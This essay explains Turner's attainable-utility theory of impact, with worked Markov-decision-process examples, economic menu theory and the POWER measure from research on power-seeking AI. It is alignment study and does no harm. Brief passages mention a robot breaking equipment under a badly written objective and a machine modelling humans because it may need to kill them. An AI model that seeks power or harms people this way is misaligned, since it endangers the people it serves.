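# Value impact and objective impact: splitting what an event does to an agent into goal-relative and goal-independent parts

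## What it means for an event to matter to an agent

The impact of an event on an agent is the change it makes to the agent's ability to get what it wants. Suppose a town closes its footbridge for repairs. A woman who fishes from the harbour wall on the far side loses the best fishing within walking distance. A baker at the near end doesn't fish, but half his customers used to cross the bridge, so he will sell less bread. The closure has little impact on their neighbour, who walks the other way each morning to sit by a pond. Alex Turner (2019) makes the same point in *Deducing Impact* about traffic jams, which matter a lot to a commuter who is already late and little to anyone else.

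Other events harm almost everyone. A flood that cut every road out of town would set back the angler, the baker and the neighbour, and probably also a newcomer whose tastes nobody knew. Turner's post belongs to *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence he published as TurnTrout on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. The sequence treats the impact on an agent as the sum of two parts, one that depends on what the agent wants and one that does not.

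Turner began studying impact because designers often fail to write everything they care about into a machine's objective. His doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its objective is badly written. Even if the designers correct the objective at once, the equipment stays broken. But Turner's account of impact applies to any agent, including people.

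In this literature, a *goal* is a function that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. It covers everything the agent cares about, with each thing weighed against the rest, so the baker's goal includes his bread, his sleep and his children. Economists call this a utility function. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical score, usually call it a reward function.

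*Attainable utility* is how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its current situation if it follows its best plan. The bridge closure leaves the angler worse off even if she is asleep in bed when it happens and has neither caught nor lost a fish, because she can no longer expect to do as well. An event can also change an agent's plan without changing its attainable utility. Someone who likes two cafés equally and finds one of them shut changes his plan for the morning but is no worse off.

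A change is also relative to a *baseline*, the situation with which one compares the result of the event. Turner writes that "Impact is Comparative", and his baseline is what the agent expected. People who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would find it momentous to learn that it won't, but the sun's survival has no impact on everyone else because they already expected it. One could also compare the result with how things stood just before the event or, if the event is an agent's action, with what would have happened if that agent had done nothing.

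### A small world with numbers

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that moves through a world one step at a time. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action), and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and about a thousandth as much if γ is 0.5.

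A reward function R then specifies the agent's goal. In *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), R(s) is the immediate utility of being in state s. Separating the environment from the goal helps when considering many goals at once. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of research on limiting the side effects of AI systems, first defines an environment by its states, actions, transitions and discount rate, then attaches a set of reward functions to it.

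A *policy* is a complete plan: it assigns an action to every state. Each policy has a value at each state, namely the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy for ever. The *optimal value function* is the highest value that any policy achieves:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\ \middle|\ s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

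Here π stands for the policy, $s_t$ for the state at step t and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance events. This is the formal counterpart of attainable utility for goal R in state s. There is also a step-by-step version, which is easier to use by hand:

$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*_R(s')$$

The optimal value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the best next move, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In a finite world, the best plans from different states do not conflict, so we can speak of "the best plan" without specifying a starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem behind this, sometimes called the fundamental theorem of Markov decision processes: a policy is optimal from every state at once exactly when it picks, in each state, an action with the highest optimal value.

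A smaller version of the town has only three states: home, pond and harbour. From home, an agent can stay where it is, take the path to the pond or take the bridge to the harbour. Either trip takes one step, and an agent that reaches the pond or the harbour stays there for good. One possible goal, called quiet, gives 1 point for each step at the pond and nothing anywhere else. Another, called fishing, gives 1 point for each step at the harbour, half a point for each step at the pond, where the fish are small, and nothing at home. The discount rate is 0.9.

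For the fishing goal, staying at the harbour forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From home, those rewards start one step later, so going to the harbour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going to the pond is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Going to the harbour is the best plan, so the attainable utility for fishing is 9. For the quiet goal, the harbour is worth 0 and the pond is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

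When the bridge closes, quiet stays at 9 because the path is still available, but fishing drops from 9 to 4.5 because it now depends on the pond.

| Attainable utility at home | Both exits open | Bridge closes | Path closes | Both close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fishing | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |

The impact on an agent with goal R is the change in $V^*_R$. So the closure of the bridge has an impact of −4.5 on an agent that wants to fish and of 0 on an agent that wants quiet, and there is no further fact about "the" impact of the closure. One event has as many impacts as there are goals. (It would be a mistake to read the two 9s as equal amounts of anything. Doubling every reward in the fishing goal would double its whole row without altering a single plan.)

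Closing the path removes an option that the angler rather liked, but the impact on her is zero, because $V^*_R$ depends only on the best plan and the pond was her second choice. The loss may show up later. If the bridge closes after the path, her value falls from 9 to 0, whereas closing the bridge alone would have lowered it by 4.5. The two closures together lower her value by 9 in either order, but the share attributed to the bridge depends on the baseline, which here means whether the path was already closed.

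When an event delays an agent without stopping it, the discount rate determines how much the delay matters. If a crowd on the bridge holds the angler up for one step, the harbour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to her instead of 9, a loss of a tenth. At γ = 0.5, the same delay would halve the value she could attain. The same delay therefore matters much more to an impatient agent than to a patient one with the same goal.

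Comparing attainable utility before and after an event can also be misleading. When the angler walks to the harbour as she planned, her attainable utility rises from 9 to 10 merely because the reward is one step closer. It would be odd to call that an impact. Measured against what she expected, the change is zero: the reward she collected at home (0), plus the discounted value of where she now is (0.9 × 10), minus the value she expected (9). This quantity is known in reinforcement learning as the temporal difference error, and learning algorithms use it to correct their forecasts. It is probably the closest formal counterpart to the everyday sense that something has turned out better or worse than expected.

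### Whose prospects, and on whose information

The formula does not include the cause of the change. The drop from 9 to 4.5 is the same whether the bridge closes because of a storm, a council vote or the angler's own carelessness with a boat. The agent that causes a change is often not the agent whose prospects change, and it is easy to confuse the two.

Daniel Filan raised the point with Turner on AXRP, the podcast Filan hosts. Turner's method for limiting side effects measures how an action changes the robot's own ability to achieve various goals. But if a robot knocks over a vase while crossing a room, Filan said, the loss seems to be his, because he can no longer put the vase on his table. Turner agreed that the method measures the robot largely for convenience, since its possible actions are known, whereas a human's are hard to list or quantify. In partial defence, he said that as long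 as people can still correct the robot, and it can still do the right thing afterwards, the abilities it retains limit how much people can lose. This limit is only as reliable as the match between the robot's abilities and theirs, and Turner conceded that the two can differ. A robot might, for instance, get through more coffee per minute than its owner.

The actions and transitions in a Markov decision process are those of a particular agent, so attainable utility depends on who is acting as well as on the goal. Suppose a second angler in the town loves fishing just as much as the first but can swim to the harbour in two steps. When the bridge closes, her attainable utility drops from 9 to 8.1, while the first angler's drops to 4.5. They have the same goal and start in the same place, but the closure affects them differently because only the second angler can make that swim.

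Choosing a baseline is also harder when the event is an agent's own action. *Low impact agency* describes comparing the best the agent could do after the action with the best it could do after doing nothing at that same moment. On AXRP, Turner pointed out that doing nothing isn't possible in some environments. He described a world shaped like a branching tree, where the agent always moves forward and every move closes off some branches. In such a world, one has to choose another action as the baseline, and the impact depends on that choice.

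It remains ambiguous whether to compute attainable utility from the true transition probabilities or from the agent's beliefs about them, and the results can differ. Suppose workers close the bridge at midnight while the angler sleeps. Her attainable utility falls at midnight if we use the true probabilities, but if we use her beliefs, it stays at 9 until she meets the barrier in the morning.

Her attainable utility can also change when only her beliefs change. Suppose she hears a rumour that the bridge has closed and gives it a fifty per cent chance of being true. Her best plan is still to try the bridge. If it is open, she gets 9. If it is shut, she wastes a step and then takes the path, which is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Given her beliefs, her attainable utility is now the average of the two, about 6.5. The rumour alone has lowered it by about 2.5, and it returns to 9 if a friend tells her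 that the bridge was open all along.

Which version to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain why an event *feels* like a big deal needs the version based on the agent's beliefs. Turner's case of the exploding sun only makes sense on that reading, since an expectation is a state of mind. The true dynamics, which $V^*_R$ uses in its usual mathematical form, are needed to work out what an event did to a person's real prospects. $V^*_R$ also assumes that the agent finds the best plan and follows it. An angler who walks to the bridge out of habit every morning and stands at the barrier all day gets 0 after the closure instead of the 4.5 available to her, so for creatures with habits the optimal value is an upper limit on what they get.

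All this gives the impact of one event on one agent with one goal, but does not yet divide that impact into parts. When both exits close, quiet and fishing each lose everything, which resembles the flood. When only the bridge closes, the loss falls on fishing alone. Most real events lie somewhere between, and it is not obvious how much of the angler's loss comes from her taste for fish and how much from having fewer places to go. Even with a rule for dividing the loss, one would still have to measure the part that does not depend on her goal. That presumably means measuring her general ability, or capacity to achieve many different goals, and there are several rival ways to do that. A further question is whether the two parts trade off, so that an agent that gets more of what it particularly wants must give up some of its general ability, or take it from somebody else.

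## The two-part account: value impact and objective impact

Turner uses three imagined events to divide impact into two parts. The events appear in the first post under the heading "What is impact?" in TurnTrout's sequence, and the reader has to judge how big a deal each one is from several points of view.

The Pebblehoarders are robots on the planet Pebblia whose morality is all about collections of pebbles. One day every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless. XYZ, one of these robots, takes this about as hard as a person would take the shattering of the Earth. People would hardly care about the pebbles, though they might worry about their relations with the Pebblehoarders. But when people learn that someone is torturing humans on Iniron, a far-off planet, they feel a pull to help. XYZ feels none, since no pebbles are at stake. Even if it were on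 Iniron, it would think only about what the news meant for its own concerns.

Then an asteroid strikes the Earth. This is terrible for a person who lives there, and just as bad for XYZ if it happens to be visiting, because a dead robot can't hoard pebbles. If both are on Pebblia at the time, their reactions differ:

| | On Earth | On Pebblia |
|---|---|---|
| A person | in danger, and grieving for others | grieving for others |
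| XYZ | in danger | unaffected |

Turner treats an event's impact on an agent as the sum of *value impact*, the goal-relative part, which matters to agents with similar goals, and *objective impact*, the goal-independent part, which matters to agents in general. The danger in the left-hand column is goal-independent and the grief in the top row is goal-relative, so a person on Earth suffers both. A good event can also have both parts, as in Turner's example of a promotion. The new post matters to someone who wanted that kind of work, while the extra cash would be useful to almost anyone.

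Impact has a goal-independent part because some events matter even to agents with nothing in common. This is a little surprising, particularly to the AI alignment researchers Turner was writing for, who are used to hearing that no learning algorithm does best on every problem and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. On AXRP, he gave the intuitive reason that the ability to do one thing often goes with the ability to do another. Death removes both abilities, and a boost in speed probably improves both. He also said that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019 and wrote a later paper to look for one.

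### Objective from where one stands

"Objective" here means independent of the agent's goal, but not of the agent's position. Finding $100 in the street would be good for anyone in the finder's place, whatever they wanted, but it makes no difference to the rest of the world. Likewise, the exploding sun in Turner's other example would matter to almost any agent on Earth but might not affect an alien on a remote planet.

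One reader accepted this for death but had doubts about cash, which would be useless on Pebblia if the locals only traded pebbles for pebbles. Turner agreed that resources matter because of what they make possible later, which depends heavily on the setting. So an agent's "position" has to include the local economy as well as its place and time. It also has to include the agent's body, because when the sea floods a forest, survival becomes harder for the deer and easier for the fish.

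That suggests testing whether an event still matters as much to an agent when its goal is swapped for another and everything else about its position stays the same. The answer can depend on details of the event. The same reader was unmoved by the asteroid at first because the story didn't say where it landed or how much damage it did, so the damage might have been trivial.

The account adds value impact and objective impact without ranking them, so "objective" does not mean more important. One reader took it to rank survival and the freedom to pursue one's goals above getting any particular thing. Value impact can be the larger part of a loss. For example, a parent whose child dies may lose most of what she cared about while keeping nearly all of her general ability to pursue goals.

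### Impact and change in the world

Impact isn't just a matter of how much the world changes. Early in 2018, Turner thought that it was closely related to changes in the identity of objects, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. He later listed counterexamples in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), including losing his keys, failing a critical test and having his heart broken. Hardly any objects change in these cases, but they feel like big deals. Conversely, jumbling up a group of stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but wouldn't matter to anyone.

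Turner then argues more generally that feelings of impact don't come from comparing states of the world. Such a comparison would either depend on the person's *ontology*, their picture of what the world is made of, or not, and he argues that neither option fits. He predicts that receiving a $20,000 bonus would feel the same as it does now if you had no idea what anything is made of but could still go about your day, so the feeling doesn't seem to depend on the ontology.

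But people sometimes go through an *ontological crisis*, in which a new view of the world seems to rule out the things they valued. For example, someone learns that there are only particles and decides that love can't exist. Turner had such a crisis about two years before he wrote the post, and he remembers being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. If the feeling that something is a big deal had nothing to do with ontology, the crisis should not have affected it. His own account easily explains the confusion, because a person who can't tell what is worth having can't tell whether she has become less able to get it.

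The example of the stars is more convincing than that of the bonus. Someone who knows no physics still pictures a world with money, shops and rent, so a defender of the state-based view can say that the bonus changes the world *as that person pictures it*.

Ricardo Meneghin defended the state-based view in the comments. He pointed out that no real agent compares full descriptions of the universe. It uses an internal representation that gives no weight to the air it pushes aside when it moves and a lot of weight to whatever affects its plans. Change in that representation, he argued, would be a useful measure of impact and would take no extra work to obtain. This deals with the stars, but the weights depend on what affects the agent's utility, so the measure already relies on the agent's goal. The weights also belong to whichever agent does the measuring. Meneghin's example is a machine that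 represents humans in detail because it may need to kill them. Its measure would track how much humans matter to its plans, which may have little to do with how well they fare.

Kaj Sotala suggested how such a representation might arise. A pile of money could be fifty steps in front of someone, behind her, or to either side. She can treat all of these situations as "money within reach", because a short walk gets her the money in each case. Moving the pile from the Moon to Alpha Centauri has no impact on her, since she couldn't reach it in either place. On this view, people think about impact in terms of states, but they have already grouped the states by what they can get from them. This explains why the state-based view is so tempting and resolves most of the disagreement with it.

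A commenter called riceissa also raised a practical objection, that a change of state looks easier to calculate than a change in attainable utility, which seems to require a detailed understanding of what people value. TurnTrout replied that the theory only describes why people find things impactful and is not yet a proposal for what to build.

johnswentworth raised a more basic difficulty, about what attainable utility is. People's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things may not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, may want them to be happy. If her attainable utility is how happy she can come to expect the ghosts to be, then tricking her into believing they are happy counts as getting her what she wants. If it is the ghosts' actual happiness, there is nothing to measure if ghosts don't exist. Turner agreed and added the case of a person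 who will realise, if she keeps thinking, that she is about to drive off a cliff. Distracting her keeps her estimate of her prospects higher. He conceded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use directly as a machine's objective.

### Is it true by definition?

A reader of *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post in which Turner defines impact, struggled to see how the definition was more than a tautology. Turner agreed that it was tautological, but thought it worth stating because earlier research had described impact as disruption of the environment and missed this point.

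Two counterexamples came up in the same discussion. When a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go, the driver's plan changes but his prospects may not, as with the man who found one of his two cafés shut. One commenter wanted to call this change of plan an impact, but that disagreement is mostly about what the word means.

The other counterexample is harder to dismiss. It involves a distant planet of aliens, some joyful and some suffering, in proportions that cancel out exactly by your moral standards. You can't affect the planet, and you learn that something has vaporised it. Your attainable utility is unchanged, but the commenter thought the news would still feel like a big deal, and suggested that the feeling is only a proxy for changes in what we can achieve. Turner said he wouldn't feel impacted, only that he had learned a new fact.

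Here two people consulted their feelings and got different answers, and there is little other evidence. About twenty people read the early posts before publication, and Turner reported that they shared the intuitions, though he allowed that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like him. By the end of the sequence he was 95 per cent confident that the theory describes how people feel impacted, which seems high for a psychological claim based on this sort of evidence. The change in attainable utility is nevertheless a well-defined quantity in a Markov decision process, whether or not it matches anyone's feelings.

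### The sum as a formula

Turner states the sum only in words. One way to make it precise is to choose a *goal distribution*, D, which gives each possible goal a weight. Write $\Delta V_R$ for the total impact on an agent with goal R, that is, $V^*_R(\text{after}) - V^*_R(\text{before})$. The goal-independent part is then the average of this change over all the goals in D, and the goal-relative part is whatever remains:

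$$\Delta V_R = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{R'\sim D}\left[\Delta V_{R'}\right]}_{\text{goal-independent}} + \underbrace{\left(\Delta V_R - \mathbb{E}_{R'\sim D}\left[\Delta V_{R'}\right]\right)}_{\text{goal-relative}}$$

The first term is the same for every goal. The second is the gap between each goal's change and the average change, so it varies by goal and averages to zero over D.

This is a natural reading of Turner's words, but not the only one. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the *average optimal value* of a state as the mean of $V^*_R$ over a distribution of goals, and they base POWER, their measure of general ability, on this average. The goal-independent part above is the change in that average.

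If quiet and fishing have equal weight in the town with the pond and the harbour, closing the bridge causes an average loss of 2.25, because the loss is 4.5 for fishing and zero for quiet. Half of the angler's loss is therefore goal-independent, and the other half comes from her taste for fish. Closing both exits causes a loss of 9 for each goal, so the average loss is 9 and the goal-relative part is zero for everyone. These results match the intuition about the flood, but the split depends on the weights. If quiet had nine-tenths of the weight, the average loss from the bridge closure would be only 0.45, and nine-tenths of the angler's loss would be goal-relative.

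Two goals are too few to represent goals in general. Suppose instead that an agent can choose one of three options, and that each goal gives each option a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent's attainable utility is the value of its best option. Turner and colleagues give the expected value of one such draw as 1/2 and the expected maximum of two draws as 2/3. For three draws, the expected maximum is 3/4.

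When one option disappears, average attainable utility falls from 3/4 to 2/3, a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. But the loss is close to that amount for very few goals. It is zero for the two-thirds of goals whose best option is still available. For the other third, only the second-best option remains, and the loss averages 1/4.

Consider an agent that values the three options at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The formula splits the impact on it like this:

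| Option lost | Total impact | Goal-independent part | Goal-relative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.083 | −0.417 |
| Worth 0.4 | 0 | −0.083 | +0.083 |
| Worth 0.2 | 0 | −0.083 | +0.083 |

In the bottom row, the agent loses an option it was never going to use, and the formula gives a small harm and a small benefit that exactly cancel. This looks wrong because nothing has benefited the agent. The +0.083 only means that the agent's goal fared better than the average goal did.

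The −0.083 is easier to understand as the loss an agent would expect if it didn't yet know its own goal. A student who doesn't know what career she wants, or who may change her mind, is worse off when a profession closes to her, even if it turns out she would never have chosen it. But $V^*_R$ assumes one fixed goal, and an agent that knows its goal and will never change it loses nothing in the bottom row.

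The oddity also shows that the formula doesn't quite match Turner's description. He said that objective impact matters to agents in general, but losing one option in three matters only to a minority, and the average spreads their loss over all agents. One could define the goal-independent part more strictly, as the amount an agent would lose under at least nine goals in ten. For a single missing option that amount is zero, so the top row becomes 0 and −0.5 and the bottom row becomes 0 and 0, which seems right. If all three options disappear and leave the agent with nothing, the loss is at least 0.46 under nine goals in ten, so the agent's loss of 0.9 splits into 0.46 and 0.44. But the account gives no reason to choose nine in ten over eight in ten or ninety-nine in a hundred.

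### Events that matter to some goals

When the post came out, one reader doubted that the distinction was robust, because Turner offered no general way to tell the two kinds of impact apart. Turner took the question to be whether some impacts matter to half of all agents, or a tenth, or one in ten thousand. He answered that any natural event affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, so the difference should be obvious most of the time. An exception would have to be something bizarre, such as a rule that shuts down every agent whose goal begins with a 0 when written in code.

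This has some merit, since the real world has a great many options. In the example above, losing one option affects a third of all goals. With a hundred options, it would affect only one goal in a hundred, while death would still affect nearly all of them.

But another reader gave a natural example that seems to fall between value impact and objective impact. Getting into a PhD programme at Berkeley had felt like a big deal to this reader, who didn't value being a student there for its own sake. The place came with some pay, which almost anyone could use. But its main benefit was making it easier to learn about AI alignment and spend time with friends in the area, and plenty of agents want neither. The reader's simpler example was a non-transferable $100 voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops. Going blind, which was on Turner's three-minute list, is a more serious case. It would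 set back a very large number of goals, but a composer would probably lose less than a painter.

The formula can handle these cases because it splits each event's impact into two amounts instead of sorting events into two kinds. Suppose $100 in cash is worth 100 to every goal, and the voucher is worth 100 to one goal in twenty and nothing to the rest. The impact of the cash is 100, all of it goal-independent. For someone who loves video games, the voucher is also worth 100, but only 5 is goal-independent and the other 95 is goal-relative.

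The losses also vary between goals. When one option in three disappears, their standard deviation is about 0.16, twice the average loss. When all three disappear, it is about 0.19, a quarter of the average. A low ratio of standard deviation to average means that the event affects different goals similarly, which is close to what Turner seems to have meant by an objective impact. Going blind would presumably fall between the two.

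Even the asteroid doesn't harm an agent that considers every outcome equally good, since that agent loses nothing when it dies. Turner raised this objection himself but set such agents aside. He wrote that people aren't like that, and that nobody is likely to meet or build such an agent, since it wouldn't do much. He added that these goals have very little weight under any reasonable distribution. That is true in the three-option example, where the chance of an exact tie is zero and fewer than 3 goals in 100 put all three values within 0.1 of each other, but it depends on drawing the values independently from a continuous range. If there were instead a thousand outcomes, and each goal gave 1 to a single outcome and 0 to all the others, then with equal weight on these goals, 997 in every 1,000 would be indifferent between any three given outcomes. Losing one of the three would matter to only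 one goal in a thousand.

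## Measuring the goal-independent part as an average over goals

If the goal-independent part of an impact is the average change in attainable utility across goals, then an agent's general ability is its attainable utility averaged over goals. Economists came up with almost the same quantity forty years before Turner, while studying people who don't yet know what they will want.

### Menus for an uncertain future

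Suppose the angler books a day out a week in advance, and her ticket determines which places she can choose from on the day. Economists call such a set of options a menu or an opportunity set. In the standard theory, a menu is as good as the best thing on it, so if she likes the harbour better than the pond, a ticket for both is worth no more to her than a ticket for the harbour. But if she doesn't know what mood she will be in, she may prefer a ticket for both to a ticket for either one alone.

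The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out which rankings of menus a person like this could have. He started from a finite set of items and put three conditions on the ranking. First, the person can compare any two menus, and her preferences never run in a circle. Second, a menu is at least as good as any part of it. Third, if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding the same items to a longer menu that contains it doesn't help either.

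The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose that adding the reservoir to a ticket for the harbour and the pond makes it no better. Then in every mood, the harbour or the pond must suit her at least as well as the reservoir, and that stays true if the ticket also covers the cinema. Oars are useless without a boat, but they don't violate the condition, because the person takes only one item from the menu and a boat with oars has to be a separate item.

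Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a finite list of tastes, each with its own utility function $u_s$, such that the person ranks every menu A by

$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

For each taste, one finds the utility of the best item on the menu, then adds up these utilities. A taste here is a goal, and the utility of the best item is the attainable utility for that goal. Anyone whose ranking meets the three conditions therefore ranks situations as if by adding up attainable utility over some list of goals. The theorem gives some support to measuring general ability this way, because none of the conditions involves tastes or sums.

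Some people mind having extra options, though. A man on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes want to commit themselves by limiting their options. A plain sum of best items can't represent these preferences, because adding an item never makes the best one worse.

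Nehring (1999) gives a simple proof of Kreps's theorem using conjugate Möbius inversion, which also makes it easier to see what the sum measures. For the agent that valued three options at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, attainable utility is 0.2 if the menu has any of the three, plus 0.2 if it has at least one of the best two, plus 0.5 if it has the best. Each of these conditions is a yes-or-no goal. Every taste breaks up in the same way, so the whole sum is a weighted count of the yes-or-no goals that the menu can satisfy.

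### What choices between menus leave open

Kreps's theorem guarantees that some list of tastes fits the person's choices, but many lists may fit them. Someone who ranks menus drawn from three places purely by length may have three possible moods, each with a different place as the only one she likes. Or she may have six moods, one for each order of preference, with 1 point for her favourite place, half a point for the next and nothing for the last. Either way, longer menus rank higher and menus of equal length tie. Dekel and colleagues largely remove this ambiguity by having the person choose between menus of lotteries. Her choices then show how she trades one thing off against another, and essentially only one set of tastes fits them.

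The importance of each taste is harder to determine. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) points out that existing representations that treat the sum as an expectation can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. In this natural reading of the sum, taste s has probability μ(s) and the menu is worth $\sum_s \mu(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$, as Sadowski writes it in a working paper.

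Suppose one angler has an 80 per cent chance of waking up wanting the harbour and a 20 per cent chance of wanting the pond, and whichever she wants is worth 1 to her. A second angler has a 20 per cent chance of wanting the harbour, which is then worth 4 to her, and an 80 per cent chance of wanting the pond, which is then worth 0.25. The place an angler doesn't want is worth nothing to her. For both of them, a harbour ticket is worth 0.8 on average, a pond ticket 0.2 and a ticket for both places 1. They will therefore always choose the same tickets, although the first expects to spend the day at the harbour and the second at the pond.

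One way round this is to look at how choices respond to news. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the probability of each taste depends on an outside fact, such as a weather forecast, while the utility of each item depends only on the taste. Suppose a harbour ticket is worth 2 and a pond ticket 0.5 when the forecast is fine, and 1 and 0.75 when it is wet. If she has only two possible moods, their probabilities sum to 1 under both forecasts only if getting her wish is worth 4 in the harbour mood and 1 in the pond mood. Her chance of wanting the harbour is then a half when the forecast is fine and a quarter when it is wet. This method works only if the forecast changes how likely she is to want the harbour and not how much she would enjoy it.

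Ahn and Sarver instead add data on what the person later picks from the menu, which would distinguish the two anglers almost at once. If the person correctly anticipates her own choices, both kinds of data together uniquely determine the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities. Ahn and Sarver also describe people who, when choosing the menu, overlook a taste they later turn out to have.

We can't use anyone's choices this way to compute an average over the goals that agents *in general* might have. Whoever computes it has to supply each goal's weight and scale, and only the product of the two affects the result.

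### From menus to futures

An agent in a Markov decision process doesn't pick one item and stop. It chooses a whole future, which Turner and colleagues describe by a *visit distribution*. This is a list with one number for each state, namely the number of steps that the agent expects to spend there, with later steps discounted. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

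where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state that the agent is in at step t and a 0 for every other state.

In the town with the pond and the harbour, an agent at home has three possible futures. At γ = 0.9, with the states in the order home, pond, harbour, their visit distributions are (10, 0, 0), (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9). Each adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). A future's value for a goal is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The fishing goal has rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, so going to the pond is again worth 4.5 and going to the harbour is worth 9.

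The set of visit distributions available from a state, written $\mathcal{F}(s)$, plays the part of Kreps's menu. Attainable utility is the value of the best item on it, so the average optimal value for a goal distribution D is

$$V^*_D(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[\max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f}(\gamma)^\top \mathbf{r}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards that goal R assigns to the states. Turner and colleagues connect this to the dispositional view of power in philosophy, which holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

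Suppose each goal gives each state in the town a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent at home collects the reward for being there once, then stays forever in the place with the highest reward. On average, that comes to 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25. An agent at the pond has to stay there, so its average is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

As a measure of ability, this number has two faults. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about. If most goals happened to favour standing on a bridge, everybody would count as more able while crossing one. The number also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the visit distributions do. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and multiply what is left by (1 − γ)/γ:

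$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The multiplier makes the remaining visit numbers add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards under the best plan for each goal, averaged again over all the goals. This puts it on the same scale as the rewards themselves. In the town, POWER is (7.25 − 0.5)/9 = 0.75 at home and 0.5 at the pond or the harbour. If the bridge closes while the agent is at home, its POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3. This loss of 1/12 is the same as when one option in three disappears, and here it doesn't depend on the discount rate.

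Both POWER and Kreps's sum rest on the assumption that the agent learns its goal before it has to choose. Turner defines the value of this information as the average optimal value minus the optimal value for the *average goal*, and shows that it is never negative. In the town, the average goal gives every state a reward of 0.5, so the agent gets a value of 5 whatever it does. The average optimal value is 7.25, and the other 2.25 comes from knowing the goal in time. If the agent had to commit to a plan before learning its goal, more options would be worthless and closing the bridge would not lower its average value.

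### Three hotel guests

Turner and colleagues compare three states that give an agent different amounts of freedom. The states are like three hotel guests, each in a room for tonight. The first must stay in that room forever. The second can move to another room and stay in either for as long as she likes. The third can also use a second room, but only for one night at a time, and he must then spend at least one night back in his own. Each goal again gives each room a reward between 0 and 1.

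The first guest's POWER is 1/2, the mean of a single draw. The second guest's is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. For the third guest, call the reward for his own room x and the reward for the other room y. If x is higher, he stays put and gets x every night. If y is higher, he alternates from tomorrow on, which puts a weight of 1/(1 + γ) on y and γ/(1 + γ) on x. In both cases his future is worth (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). The averages of max(x, y) and x are 2/3 and 1/2, so

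$$\mathrm{POWER} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.611.

| | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Second room for one night at a time | 1.11 | 0.611 | 5.79 | 0.588 |
| Two rooms, free choice | 1.17 | 0.667 | 6.5 | 0.667 |

The third guest's POWER is close to 2/3 if he is very impatient, because he cares mainly about tomorrow night, when he can have either room. It falls towards 7/12 (about 0.583) as he becomes more patient, because the nights when he has to go back count for more.

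It may seem odd that the first guest, who has no choices at all, has a POWER of 1/2. But some goals are well served by that room, just as some would be well served by death if death were a state in the model. A single value of POWER therefore means little on its own, and it is the difference between states that matters. (The differences also depend on the goal distribution: if every goal rewards only the first guest's room, he has the most POWER of the three.)

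### How POWER behaves

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in the discount rate γ, meaning that a change in γ changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of that change. So POWER has a definite value at γ = 0, where it depends only on the best next step, and at γ = 1, where it depends only on the best long-run average reward.

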